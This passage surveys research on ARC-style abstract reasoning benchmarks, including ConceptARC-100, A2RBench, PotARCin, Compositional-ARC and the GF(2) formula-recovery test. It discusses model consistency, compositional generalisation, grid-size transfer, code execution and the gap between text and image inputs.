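ConceptARC, public since 2023, is a set of 160 handmade ARC-style puzzles, ten for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "count". Mondorf and colleagues built a generator that makes new puzzles for the same concepts. Each new puzzle is a program with three parts. The *layout* sets what the input grid contains and how the objects are arranged, the *selector* picks the objects or regions to change, and the *action* changes them.

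In one example, the layout has a hollow yellow rectangle and several single red cells. If the selector picks the objects inside the rectangle and the action turns them green, this makes an "inside and outside" puzzle. If the selector instead picks the objects above some reference object, the same layout and action make an "above and below" puzzle. We could build the row puzzle's fill rule in the same way, with a layout of one coloured cell in an empty row, a selector that picks that cell, and an action that extends its colour to both ends.

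Some combinations make no sense. For example, a selector for objects inside a container only works with a layout that has a container. The concept restricts the choice further. Eight of the concepts, such as "inside and outside", mainly restrict the selector, while the other eight, such as "count", restrict the action.

The program can produce as many examples as needed. For each one, it draws a random scene within the limits of the layout, then applies the selector and the action to get the output. The generator rejects unsuitable scenes and requires the demonstrations to differ in properties that matter to the rule. For some puzzles, it also requires that any configuration in a query has appeared in a demonstration. The queries are a mild test because they come from the same program as the demonstrations, and nobody has deliberately made them larger or more unusual.

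The resulting dataset, ConceptARC-100, has 100 puzzles for each concept, or 1,600 in total. Each puzzle has three demonstrations and ten queries. Mondorf and colleagues excluded copies of the original ConceptARC puzzles. To find duplicates, they also ran the programs from different concepts on each other's inputs, and they replaced the five pairs they found. An annotator who did not know the intended concepts named the right concept for 96.75% of the puzzles.

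### Right once, or right every time?

Requiring a system to answer all ten queries correctly makes a lucky pass very unlikely. In the row puzzle, if the coloured cell is equally likely to be in any of the three positions, a system using the copy rule would answer a third of the queries correctly, but it would get all ten right in only one of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 puzzles on average. It would get at least one of the ten right 98% of the time, so a single correct answer among ten is very weak evidence that a system has inferred the right rule.

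Mondorf and colleagues tested eight open-weight reasoning models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 63.48% of the queries correctly. It solved at least one of the ten queries on 93.21% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23.17%.

We can compare these figures with two simple cases. If the model had a 63.48% chance of solving each query and its errors were independent, it would solve all ten queries on about 1% of the puzzles (0.6348¹⁰) and at least one on nearly all of them. If it instead either found the rule and applied it perfectly or missed it completely, both percentages would be 63.48%.

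The actual results lie between the two. Qwen3.5-27B answered every query in a puzzle correctly about twenty times as often as it would if its errors were independent, so its errors cluster on certain puzzles. It has a dependable method for only some of the rules. But on 70% of the puzzles, it got some queries right and others wrong. On those puzzles, it solved (63.48 − 23.17) / 70.04 ≈ 58% of the queries.

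The model answered each query in a separate response, so it had to infer the rule from the demonstrations ten times and may have settled on different rules. It may also have found the right rule every time and made mistakes in writing out the grids. Even a model that always infers the right rule and writes 95% of its grids correctly would solve all ten queries only 60% of the time. The all-ten score therefore measures how reliable the whole process is, but it doesn't show which step failed or whether the model had a single rule that broke down on certain inputs.

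Puzzles without a clear solution cannot explain most of Qwen3.5-27B's failures. After correcting the faulty puzzles from their first review, Mondorf and colleagues had a second reviewer check all 1,600. The reviewer judged 1,596 valid, and they revised the other four. The models' answers are further evidence. For 68.88% of the puzzles, every query got a correct answer from at least one model, which is three times the share that Qwen3.5-27B solved completely. However, the reviewers saw the test examples next to the demonstrations, which makes a rule easier to recognise, so we can't infer from their verdicts how often people would solve these puzzles unaided.

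### Which concepts are hard?

The models did best on concepts that depend on position in the grid and worst on those that require comparing or counting. The table shows Qwen3.5-27B's scores on some of the new puzzles and on the original ConceptARC.

| Concept | ConceptARC-100 | Original ConceptARC |
|---|---|---|
| Center | 83.27% | 97.78% |
| Extend to boundary | 80.73% | 94.44% |
| Above and below | 73.40% | 93.33% |
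| Order | 40.27% | 73.33% |
| Same and different | 36.27% | 95.56% |
| Count | 33.30% | 91.11% |
| All 16 concepts | 63.48% | 86.67% |

Only "order", which requires ranking objects by a property such as height or size, is among the weakest concepts in both columns. The model did very well on the original puzzles for "count" and "same and different", so it can hardly lack these concepts altogether. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that how the answer is drawn may matter for "count". The original puzzles usually show the count as a separate bar, while the new ones draw it as coloured bars or stripes on top of the input grid.

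The overall drop of 23 points may also reflect contamination, because the original puzzles have been public for years. Mondorf and colleagues think the new puzzles are no harder than the old ones, which would support this explanation. But that is their impression from reviewing the puzzles, and the two sets differ in how counts appear as well as in age.

Among the other models, Gemma-4-31B scored 58.00%, GPT-OSS-120B 45.41% and Qwen3-32B only 10.50%. Qwen3-32B is slightly larger than Qwen3.5-27B but one generation older. The generation gap may explain most of the sixfold difference between their scores, although Qwen3-32B also had less than half as many tokens for its reasoning. Mondorf and colleagues chose open-weight models so that others could reproduce the results. They didn't test the leading commercial models or give any model tools for writing and running code, so their results don't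 settle how consistent the strongest systems are.

### Would more demonstrations help?

Mondorf and colleagues also trained two small networks from scratch on the demonstrations of all 1,600 puzzles. VARC, a vision network that learns a separate vector for each task, solved 17.59% of the queries, but it solved all ten queries on only 2% of the puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model solved 7.43% of the queries, and all ten on 0.1% of the puzzles.

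They then used the generator to raise the number of demonstrations per puzzle from three to 24 and retrained VARC. It now scored 77.4% on the same queries and solved all ten queries on 58.3% of the puzzles. If its errors were independent, that accuracy would lead it to solve all ten on only about 8% of puzzles. With 24 demonstrations, VARC therefore comes much closer to either having a puzzle's rule or not having it.

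This is better than any of the language models did, but they saw only three demonstrations. VARC starts with only the knowledge its developers built into the design, so in Chollet's terms it makes up for weak priors with more experience. This experiment doesn't show whether 24 demonstrations would make a large language model equally consistent.

### What the models represent internally

A model might recognise what kind of rule a puzzle uses but still fail to apply it consistently. To study this, Mondorf and colleagues recorded each language model's internal activity just after it had read the third demonstration, and averaged that activity over eight sets of demonstrations for each puzzle. They then compared puzzles in groups of three, where two shared a type of action, such as recolouring, and the third had a different one. If the internal activity did not depend on the type of action,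 the two puzzles with the same action would be closer together 50% of the time.

In layer 39 of Qwen3.5-27B, the figure rose to 73.4% for puzzles that shared an action, compared with 64.5% for a shared concept, 62.5% for a shared layout and 57.7% for a shared selector. So the model groups puzzles more by what happens to the objects than by which objects it happens to. Visual similarity seems to explain little of this, since the figure for actions fell by only 1.8 points when the comparison covered only visually similar puzzles. VARC's learned vectors showed the same pattern more strongly, with 86.2% for actions.

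These correlational findings show that the network contains information about the action, but not that it uses this information to produce an answer. Mondorf and colleagues suggest testing this by shifting the representation of one puzzle towards a different group and checking whether the model then applies that group's action. The grouping also leaves much of the rule unspecified, so a model may detect that a puzzle involves recolouring and still recolour the wrong objects.

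### The same rule on a larger grid

The queries in ConceptARC-100 resemble the demonstrations. Nishat and colleagues varied the inputs in a controlled way using ARC-TGI, a collection of 461 human-checked puzzle generators, most of them based on existing ARC tasks. They trained three small language models on its puzzles. Qwen3-1.7B is an ordinary language model, which reads the prompt and writes the answer as one continuous text. T5Gemma, with about 2 billion parameters, has one part that reads the prompt and another that writes the answer. Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B is a mixture of experts with about 14 billion parameters, of which it uses 2.7 billion at a time.

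The easiest test uses new puzzles from generators that the models trained on. Qwen3-1.7B solved 54.4% of these, the mixture of experts 32.8% and T5Gemma 21.1%. Accuracy varied widely between rules. Qwen3-1.7B solved more than 80% of puzzles from about 50 of the 191 generators, but close to none from many others. It had trained on all of these rules, so even repeated training on a rule often failed to make the model reliable at applying it.

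Nishat and colleagues tested what they call spatial transfer by keeping the generators the same and changing only the grid size. They counted grids of up to 15 × 15 cells as small and anything bigger as large. They report no separate test in which objects appear in unfamiliar positions.

| Model | Trained on | Small test grids | Large test grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | small grids | 68.5% | 24.3% |
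| Qwen3-1.7B | large grids | 51.4% | 65.0% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | small grids | 53.1% | 12.7% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | large grids | 36.4% | 42.4% |
| T5Gemma | small grids | 64.4% | 5.9% |
| T5Gemma | large grids | 45.0% | 33.9% |

Some of the drop from 68.5% to 24.3% in the first row may come from grid size rather than a failure to transfer the rule, because every cell has to be right and larger grids have more cells. A model that gets 99.9% of cells right, with independent errors, would complete 80% of 15 × 15 grids but only 41% of 30 × 30 grids.

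Testing two versions of a model on the same grids, one trained on small grids and the other on large ones, avoids this problem. On large test grids, Qwen3-1.7B scored 40.7 points lower after training on small grids than after training on large ones. The gap was 29.7 points for the mixture of experts and 28.0 for T5Gemma. On small test grids, each model scored between 16 and 20 points lower after training on large grids than after training on small ones. All three models therefore learned something tied to grid size, and it lowered their scores most when the test grids were larger than the training grids. T5Gemma fits this pattern, although Nishat and colleagues describe it as an exception because it did better on small grids than on large ones after training on large grids.

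Scores fall almost to zero on the original ARC evaluation tasks. The best training checkpoint scored 3.5% for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.75% for the mixture of experts and 2.0% for T5Gemma. Even these figures overstate performance, because Nishat and colleagues picked the best checkpoints after seeing the results. The tasks are harder as well as having new rules, so the drop can't be attributed to the new rules alone. Results on unseen ARC-TGI generators would help separate the two causes, but Nishat and colleagues don't report any.

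The models were also more accurate when Nishat and colleagues trained them to write a Python program for the rule instead of the output grid. Accuracy rose from 44.3% to 52.3% for Qwen3-1.7B, from 33.7% to 59.0% for the mixture of experts, and from zero to 16.1% for T5Gemma. A program can draw a large grid as accurately as a small one, so this format might also reduce the accuracy lost when grid size changes, but the grid-size experiment used only direct answers. Increasing the number of demonstrations from one to four raised the score of Qwen3-1.7B from 36.7% to 51.9% but lowered that of T5Gemma from 43.6% to 23.4%, possibly because T5Gemma handles long prompts less well.

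The study tested very small models, with only one for each kind of architecture. It shows that a model can score well on familiar rules without being able to apply them to larger grids, but it does not show that large reasoning models have the same weakness.

### Rules written by language models

People wrote or checked the generators described so far. In *A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026), language models write the rules. This makes tasks far cheaper to create, but the models can make mistakes, so the benchmark accepts only reversible rules. A model writes a function *f* that transforms the input and a function *g* that is supposed to undo it. Software then checks that *g*(*f*(*x*)) = *x* for every input in the task. Another language model screens out trivial puzzles and those whose examples seem insufficient.

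Ma and colleagues present a proof that a task that passes the check has a unique solution, but the proof shows only that no two inputs have the same output. The check therefore catches many programming errors, but passing it does not mean that the demonstrations determine the rule. "Reverse the row" and "swap the first and last cells" are both reversible, and they agree on every row of three cells. On [1,2,3,4], the first gives [4,3,2,1] and the second gives [4,2,3,1]. The check also excludes many ordinary rules, including the fill rule, which turns both [4,0,0] and [0,4,0] into [4,4,4].

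A2RBench has 72 such rules for sequences, grids and three-dimensional blocks. Half are structural and half need outside knowledge. One of the knowledge rules turns CAT into LiHCa by treating each letter's place in the alphabet as an atomic number. A language model wrote up to nine new sets of inputs for each rule, for a total of 703 tasks. Another 351 tasks repeat the structural ones with different symbols, such as letters in place of digits.

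Since a structural rule doesn't depend on the symbols, a solver that has found the rule should do equally well with new symbols. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly did, scoring 34.2% before the change and 32.5% after. GPT-5 fell from 41.3% to 23.6%, which means much of its success depended on familiar symbols.

Some changes to the inputs made the tasks easier. On one set of edge cases, average accuracy rose to 54.8%, nearly three times the baseline. Ma and colleagues call this a paradox because these inputs were the most complex by their measure, which is an input's compressed length divided by its original length. But compression software adds a fixed amount of data to every file, so the ratio of 4.3 for these inputs means they were only a few characters long. A simpler explanation is that the inputs, which included empty structures, were so short that the models had fewer chances to make mistakes.

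Ma and colleagues tested 14 models, and Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 40.9%. On a subset of 108 tasks, they report 39.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 68.5% for people, but the human score comes from five computer science PhDs. Five computer science undergraduates scored 48.3%, and five undergraduates from other subjects scored 25.2%, well below the model. The average for all fifteen people is 47.3%. Their two breakdowns of the PhD results also contradict each other, with one giving 69.4% on three-dimensional tasks and the other 22.8%. The comparison shows that people with the right training can beat Gemini 3 Pro on these puzzles, but it doesn't establish a general human advantage.

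A low model score may also reflect short reasoning or a badly formatted answer at the settings used, rather than an inability to find the rule. Qwen3-8B got every task wrong, and Ma and colleagues classify all its responses, along with 39.7% of Gemini 3 Pro's, as collapsed reasoning or unusable output. On the subset of 108 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 23.2% and the older GPT-5 scored 38.0%, but GPT-5 used more than three times as many tokens.

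### Using one rule in five ways

Someone who has understood the fill rule can do more than fill a row. They can explain the rule, spot a mistake in an example or work backwards from an output. *PotARCin*, by Beger and colleagues, tests whether models can do the same. For each puzzle, a model sees the demonstrations and has to complete five tasks, each in a fresh conversation:

- *Definition*: write a program for the rule, which must work on hundreds of examples.
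- *Classification*: judge whether each of five pairs follows the rule. [0,6,0] → [6,6,6] does, but [0,6,0] → [0,6,6] doesn't. All five judgements must be right.
- *Constrained generation*: invent a new pair that follows the rule.
- *Editing*: repair a pair that breaks the rule.
- *Inversion*: find an input that produces a given output. For [4,4,4], the inputs [4,0,0], [0,4,0] and [0,0,4] are all correct.

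The five models that Beger and colleagues compared on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and new P-ARC puzzles also took these tests, mostly at low reasoning effort. The table gives the results on the public tasks. Its last column shows how often a model would pass all five tests if its successes were independent.

| Model | Correct output grid | All five tests | All five, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% |
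| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% |

The extra tests separate models that score similarly on the standard test. Gemini and Claude score almost the same on output grids but are 20 points apart on all five tests, and Kimi overtakes MiniMax. On P-ARC, no model passed all five tests on more than 8% of the puzzles.

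As with the ten queries in ConceptARC-100, part of the drop comes from requiring every answer to be correct. A model that passes each test 85% of the time would pass all five only 44% of the time if its errors were independent. A low rate of passing all five therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to understand the rule.

Beger and colleagues address this question more directly by looking only at puzzles where a model had written a program that solved the demonstrations and the original query. When such a model gave a wrong answer on another test, its answer agreed with its own program 21.1% of the time. They take this as evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly, but we should expect a low figure because a wrong answer has to disagree with a fully correct program. The error rates are more informative. According to their counts, models with a correct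 program still failed 16% of the generation tests and 10% of the inversion tests, and got 7% of the individual classification judgements wrong. Despite these lapses, the models usually applied the rule correctly. They also couldn't see their programs during the other tests, so they had to work out the rule again.

Some of the classification errors may not be errors, because a pair that breaks the intended rule may follow another rule that fits the demonstrations. The models were worst at rejecting wrong answers that people had produced, and people's mistakes often come from a plausible misreading of the puzzle.

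Beger and colleagues then chose 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests and repeated the set ten times with new examples. GPT-5.4 passed the full set 70% of the time, but failed at least once on 15 of the 20 puzzles. Some decline was inevitable, since they had selected the puzzles for one successful run. By contrast, for the definition test, they ran GPT-5.4's 20 original programs on up to 10,000 additional examples, and none failed.

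So for these puzzles, the rule was sound, and the inconsistency came from working it out and applying it again. A system can avoid this problem by writing its rule as code and running that code, as the coding agents in the ARC contest do. More reasoning also helps. Claude's score on all five tests fell from 37.6% to 21.8% without its thinking budget, so the low effort settings probably understate what these models could do. Their developers have since released stronger models.

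A program can still fail when the inputs change more than the demonstrations suggest. In one ARC puzzle, every grid is 3 × 3 and has one grey cell in each row, whose position determines the colour of the whole row. The re-arc generator extends this rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. When Beger and colleagues tested the models' programs on examples from re-arc, accuracy fell to roughly 3%. The demonstrations include no wider grids, so a program could fit them perfectly without correctly dividing a wider row into regions.

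## Can systems combine known steps in longer or unfamiliar ways?

A system may apply each of two rules reliably by itself and still fail when a task needs both. Systematic generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of known parts, such as filling a row and then emptying its last cell. Productivity is the ability to handle sequences longer than any seen in training. Many tests mix the two, because adding a step to a familiar sequence makes it both new and longer.

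### From one fixed language to thousands

Two early tests held back certain combinations from training. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "jump around left twice" into actions. With a random split of the 20,910 commands, the best network got 99.8% of the test right, but no network averaged more than 20.8% on commands that required longer action sequences than those in training. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), networks also did very poorly at combining a word they had learned only in isolation with other words. Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, built Procedurally Generated Matrices, picture puzzles modelled on an IQ test. Their best network did well on new combinations of familiar relations, but failed to apply those relations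 to unfamiliar kinds of object.

Networks trained on SCAN learned a single language with fixed meanings. In 2023, Lake and Baroni tried a training method called meta-learning for compositionality, which gives the network a new invented language in every training episode. In one episode, "dax" might mean a green circle, "dax fep" three green circles and "zup" a red circle, so "zup fep" must mean three red circles. Because the meanings keep changing, the network has to work them out from the examples instead of memorising them. After training on 100,000 such languages, the network interpreted new instructions about as systematically as people do.

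### Combining transformations on a grid

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 10 × 10 grids. How an object changes depends on its shape, its colour, and whether a particular other object is present. In one episode, L-shaped objects move down one cell, green objects flip, and any object that shares its grid with a grey diagonal grows into the row above. A green L therefore moves down and flips, and if the grid also contains a grey diagonal, it grows as well.

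The solver sees twelve study examples, two for each single cue and two for each pair of cues. The query then shows an object with all three cues. In an easier version, the solver instead sees three examples of the full combination.

The researchers generated 100,000 episodes, each with its own assignment of cues to transformations, and trained a network with 5.7 million parameters on most of them. The five types of transformation (moving, rotating, reflecting, extending and recolouring) make ten sets of three. The network trained on eight of these sets and was tested on the other two. Each pair of transformations belongs to three of the ten sets, so the network had practised every pair in the test, and only the sets of three were new.

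The table compares this network with three general-purpose language models and two that an ARC contest team had trained on ARC-style puzzles. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

| Model | Three examples of the full combination | Examples of single cues and pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.28% | 0.99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.08% | 2.66% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 64.04% | 0.53% |
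| Llama-3.2-3B, trained on ARC-style puzzles | 85.85% | 0.87% |
| the same, with test-time training | – | 73.70% |
| Mistral-NeMo 8B, trained on ARC-style puzzles | 95.71% | 0.70% |
| the same, with test-time training | – | 78.20% |
| 5.7-million-parameter network | 99.92% | 78.26% |

This doesn't make the small network a better reasoner in general. It had trained on 82,908 episodes of exactly this task, while the general-purpose models first saw it in the prompt. Those models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how current systems would perform.

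The two ARC-trained models are more informative. They scored below 1% at first, but test-time training on the study examples raised their scores to between 74% and 78%. They could evidently carry out the transformations but probably had not learned the convention that an object with several cues undergoes several changes. Their errors fit this explanation. The Mistral model most often applied a single transformation before the extra training, and two of the three afterwards. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) describes a similar difficulty in recognising that a query calls for a combination and matching each skill to the right step.

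### Do models need to see some combinations first?

The small network scored an average of 86.73% across four choices of held-out sets. It scored 75.27% without the single-cue examples, but only 21.01% without the pairs. So it generalized from two transformations to three much more reliably than from one to three.

Experiments with reinforcement learning show a similar pattern. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a model that had learned to solve individual problems in a finite number system. Researchers then rewarded it for solving chains of three to five problems, where each result feeds into the next. The model improved on these chains if its earlier training had included some chains of two. Otherwise it didn't improve at all, even though it had the separate skills. A model that never completes a chain earns no reward to learn from. But this can't fully explain the failure, because Lifan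 Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to compose skills it already has. *Select and Improve* acknowledges the tension between the two results.

A model that can combine two steps can often combine more. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two problems so that the second depends on the answer to the first. Models trained on these pairs did better on chains of three. Part of the benefit may come from closer supervision, because a model can rarely get the final answer right without solving the first problem.

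How hard a combination is depends on its structure as well as its number of steps. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used a game in which models combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 3 × 5 + 7 for 22. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on, and expressions with new structures. They learned balanced expressions such as (*a* + *b*) × (*c* + *d*) before deeply nested ones. They still struggled with expressions nested on the right, such as *a* − (*b* × (*c* + *d*)), even when the number of levels was the same.

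### Recovering a formula one term at a time

Koplow and colleagues designed a benchmark in which problems can grow almost without limit while the solution method stays the same. The benchmark uses GF(2), an arithmetic with only the numbers 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. A sum is therefore 1 if an odd number of its terms are 1, and 0 otherwise.

We can write any function that turns a string of zeros and ones into a single 0 or 1 as a sum of products in this arithmetic. For two variables, "*x*₁ or *x*₂" is

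*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂.

Suppose we know the first two terms and want to find the third. On the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the known terms add up to 1 and the function's output is also 1, so the missing term must be 0. On (1, 1), the known terms add up to 1 + 1 = 0 but the output is 1, so the missing term must be 1. The missing term is 1 only when both variables are 1, so it is *x*₁*x*₂.

The benchmark uses much longer sums, and each term has a switch that turns it on or off. A small version has four input bits, *v*₁ to *v*₄, and each term multiplies two of them. We know that the first term is *v*₁*v*₂, and we have two rows of data in which both terms are on:

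| Input bits | Output | Known term *v*₁*v*₂ | Unknown term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

Adding the known term to the output cancels that term and leaves the value of the unknown one. In the first row, the unknown term is 1, so both its variables must be among *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃. By the same reasoning, the second row limits them to *v*₂, *v*₃ and *v*₄, so the term is *v*₂*v*₃. A solver that ignored the known term would treat the 0 in the first row as the value of the unknown term and wrongly conclude that the unknown term includes *v*₄.

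In the full test, each term is the product of three of twelve input bits. The model receives the first *g* terms and 32 rows of data. In every row, the next term is on, all later terms are off, and each earlier term is on with probability one half. The model must name the three bits in the next term. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

The depth *g* controls how much the model has to calculate. On average, half of the *g* earlier terms are on in each row, and the model must work out all of them before the output reveals anything useful. If a solver doesn't know the earlier terms and *m* of them are on, its advantage over a coin toss in reading the new term from a single row is

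½ |1 − 2ρ|ᵐ,

where ρ is the probability that a term's product is 1. The designers keep ρ close to one half by fixing how many input bits are 1. With ten of the twelve set to 1, ρ is 120/220, or about 0.545. The advantage is then 4.5 percentage points when one unknown term is on, and only 0.4 points when two are on. Different rows taken together could still give something away, so Koplow and colleagues also ran simulated solvers that saw only the data, only the earlier terms, or only part of the information. From a depth of 31 onwards, none of them could solve the task. A solver with all the information needs no more rows at greater depth, just more arithmetic.

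### What code execution restores

The researchers first tested small Qwen3 models at depths from 0 to 31. Without tools, accuracy fell as depth increased, and even the 30-billion-parameter reasoning model was close to guessing at 31. They then tested two leading commercial models, Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8, at greater depths:

| Depth | Sol 5.6 alone | Sol 5.6 running code | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 running code |
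|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four of Sol's six failures with code at depth 255 were server errors, so running code restored nearly all the lost accuracy. Without code, the collapse must begin between depths 15 and 127, but the experiment doesn't show where.

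A control experiment suggests that code makes such a difference partly because it carries out the method for the models. The Qwen3 reasoning models solved a step at depth 31 with code, then had to solve the next step with code execution disabled. They could still see their earlier, correct program and had up to three chances to revise their answer, but they got no more than 0.4% right, about the same as guessing.

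This suggests that most failures at great depth are calculation errors. At depth 255, about 4,000 products are switched on across the 32 rows. A model that gets 99.9% of these right would still make about four mistakes, and a single mistake within a row reverses the value the model infers for the new term. Koplow and colleagues describe the result as a collapse of out-of-distribution reasoning, but the method is the same at every depth, and they give the model all the earlier terms. The test measures a model's ability to carry out long calculations without error more than its ability to find a new way of combining ideas. This distinction matters less when a model can run code, as the coding agents in the ARC contest do.

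### Is step-by-step reasoning a mirage?

Zhao and colleagues argue that the reasoning that language models write out is a "brittle mirage" and works only near the training data. In their main experiments, they train models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. A query gives a string and a sequence of operations, and the model writes out the intermediate string before the answer.

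The models were always right on sequences of operations from training. When they trained on "F1, F1", "F1, F2" and "F2, F1" and were then tested on the new sequence "F2, F2", they got 0.01% right. They typically got the first step right and the second wrong. For example, a model trained only on "F1, F2" was asked to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first step, but then applied F2 and answered HFCU. The right answer is HUSP, because F1 shifts each letter 13 places through the alphabet, and two such shifts restore the original letters.

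Some correct answers came with incorrect steps. F1 and F2 give the same result in either order, so models trained on one order always answered correctly on the other, but the intermediate string they wrote was always wrong. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell similarly says that writing out steps improves large reasoning models' accuracy, but that the text doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model.

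Models trained only on four-letter strings got every string of two, three, five or six letters wrong. Given five letters, one model answered with only four. Nishat and colleagues saw a milder version of this failure when they changed the size of ARC-style grids. Zhao and colleagues improved the results by arranging the training text so that the effective length varied.

*New formats.* The researchers also inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the query, and accuracy fell steadily as they changed more symbols. Changes to the letters and operations reduced accuracy the most. But deleting an operation turns a two-step problem into a one-step problem, so part of this drop comes from changing the task, not just its format.

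These failures may have occurred partly because the training data fit more than one rule. In the test on "F2, F2", every training sequence that began with F2 continued with F1, so "do what the second symbol says" and "after F2, always do F1" fit the data equally well. Similarly, the copy rule and the fill rule both fit the demonstrations in the row puzzle. The models made the errors that the "after F2" rule would produce.

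The models quickly learned to handle the missing sequence after a small amount of extra training in which about 1.5 in every 10,000 examples showed it. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch that slightly widens the training distribution. However, we would also expect this result if the models already knew both operations and only needed a few examples to rule out the wrong way of combining them.

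### Do results from tiny models carry over?

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects that we can learn little about large reasoning models from a model with about 600,000 parameters. He also argues that applying fixed operations to letters is computation rather than reasoning. He thinks reasoning means choosing between approaches and changing direction when one fails, which the toy task never requires. Finally, he objects that people also do badly outside the areas they know, and that the study doesn't compare its models with people.

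The best reply to the point about size is that Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in much larger models. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the letter task. Both pretrained models scored 100% on familiar queries, but did badly on the rest:

| Change from the fine-tuning data | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
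|---|---|---|
| New combination of known operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| One step instead of two | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Three steps instead of two | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| 5% noise in the query | 32.30% | 9.96% |
| 30% noise in the query | 1.09% | 0.22% |

So the failures don't come from small size alone. But the fine-tuning ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples of one narrow format. Such training may teach even a capable model to reproduce that format regardless of the query. A pretrained model with 14 billion parameters can very likely apply one operation instead of two. A fairer test of its reasoning would explain F1 and F2 in the prompt without fine-tuning the model.

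Koplow and colleagues' results also count against a strong version of the mirage claim. At depth 15, there are 220¹⁶, or about 10³⁷, possible sequences of terms up to and including the next one, so the models had almost certainly never seen the test sequences. Sol 5.6 still solved all ten problems without running any code. Large models can therefore combine familiar operations correctly in cases they haven't seen, although they become unreliable as the calculation gets longer.

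### What control over the training data buys

Researchers who fully control the training data can guarantee that a combination is new to the model. They can also trace an error to its likely source, as with the model that wrote F2 because F2 had always come second in its training data. Finally, they can add the missing cases in measured amounts to see how many the model needs.

Testing a network trained on only two operations is less realistic. Commercial models are trained on many instructions of the form "do this, then that", but little in this network's training would lead it to treat the operations as separate steps that it can rearrange. Variety in training seems to matter more than size here. Mondorf and colleagues trained a network far smaller than LLaMA3-8B on data in which the meanings of the cues kept changing, and it handled most of the new combinations.

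A more realistic version of the letter experiment would train a large model on ordinary text after removing every example of certain combinations. Researchers could then test a capable model on combinations they knew were new to it, but they would have to search a vast amount of text for examples to remove and pay to train a large model from scratch.

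## How much of a score reflects reasoning rather than perception or shortcuts?

Most of the scores so far count correct answers, which can mislead in two ways. A system may infer the right rule and still fail because it misreads the puzzle or draws the grid badly. It may also succeed with a rule the designers did not intend. Researchers look for both problems by presenting the same puzzles in different forms and having systems state their rules.

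### The same puzzle as text and as an image

People see ARC's grids as coloured pictures, but most language models receive them as rows of digits. The digits give the exact colours and grid size but make the shapes hard to see. A 5 × 5 grid with a diagonal line of 1s becomes 1000001000001000001000001 when its rows are run together. A person sees the line at once in a picture but has to count to find it in the digits.

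Models do far better when grids are given as digits in text than as images. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi et al., 2025) tested three reasoning models on the 480 queries of ConceptARC, asking for both the output grid and a rule in plain language. At medium reasoning effort, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right from text but only 5.6% from images. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 66.0% to 4.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 60.2% to 5.2%. People, who saw images, got 73% right on their first attempt.

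The models often misjudged the size of the grid when given images. More reasoning did not help o3, but access to Python raised its score to 29.2%, probably because o3 could then run image-processing software. The next table covers the runs with Python. In it, a rule can count as intended even if the grid was wrong.

| Model | Correct grid, text | Intended rule, text | Correct grid, image | Intended rule, image |
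|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When the tasks were switched to images, o3's score fell 46 points on grids but only 17 on intended rules. On about a fifth of all queries, it stated the intended rule for an image and then produced the wrong grid. Claude's score fell almost as much on rules as on grids, so it mostly failed to find the rule, perhaps because it had misread the demonstrations.

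A correct answer can also be marked wrong because of its format. Claude's text score without Python would rise from 60.2% to 72.5% if the graders accepted correct grids in formats other than the one requested.

### Describing first, then inferring

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to measure how much of the failure comes from perception. They tested vision-language models, which accept both images and text, in two stages. A model first described each image without seeing the others, so it could not notice a pattern across them. It then received all the images with their descriptions and tried to solve the puzzle.

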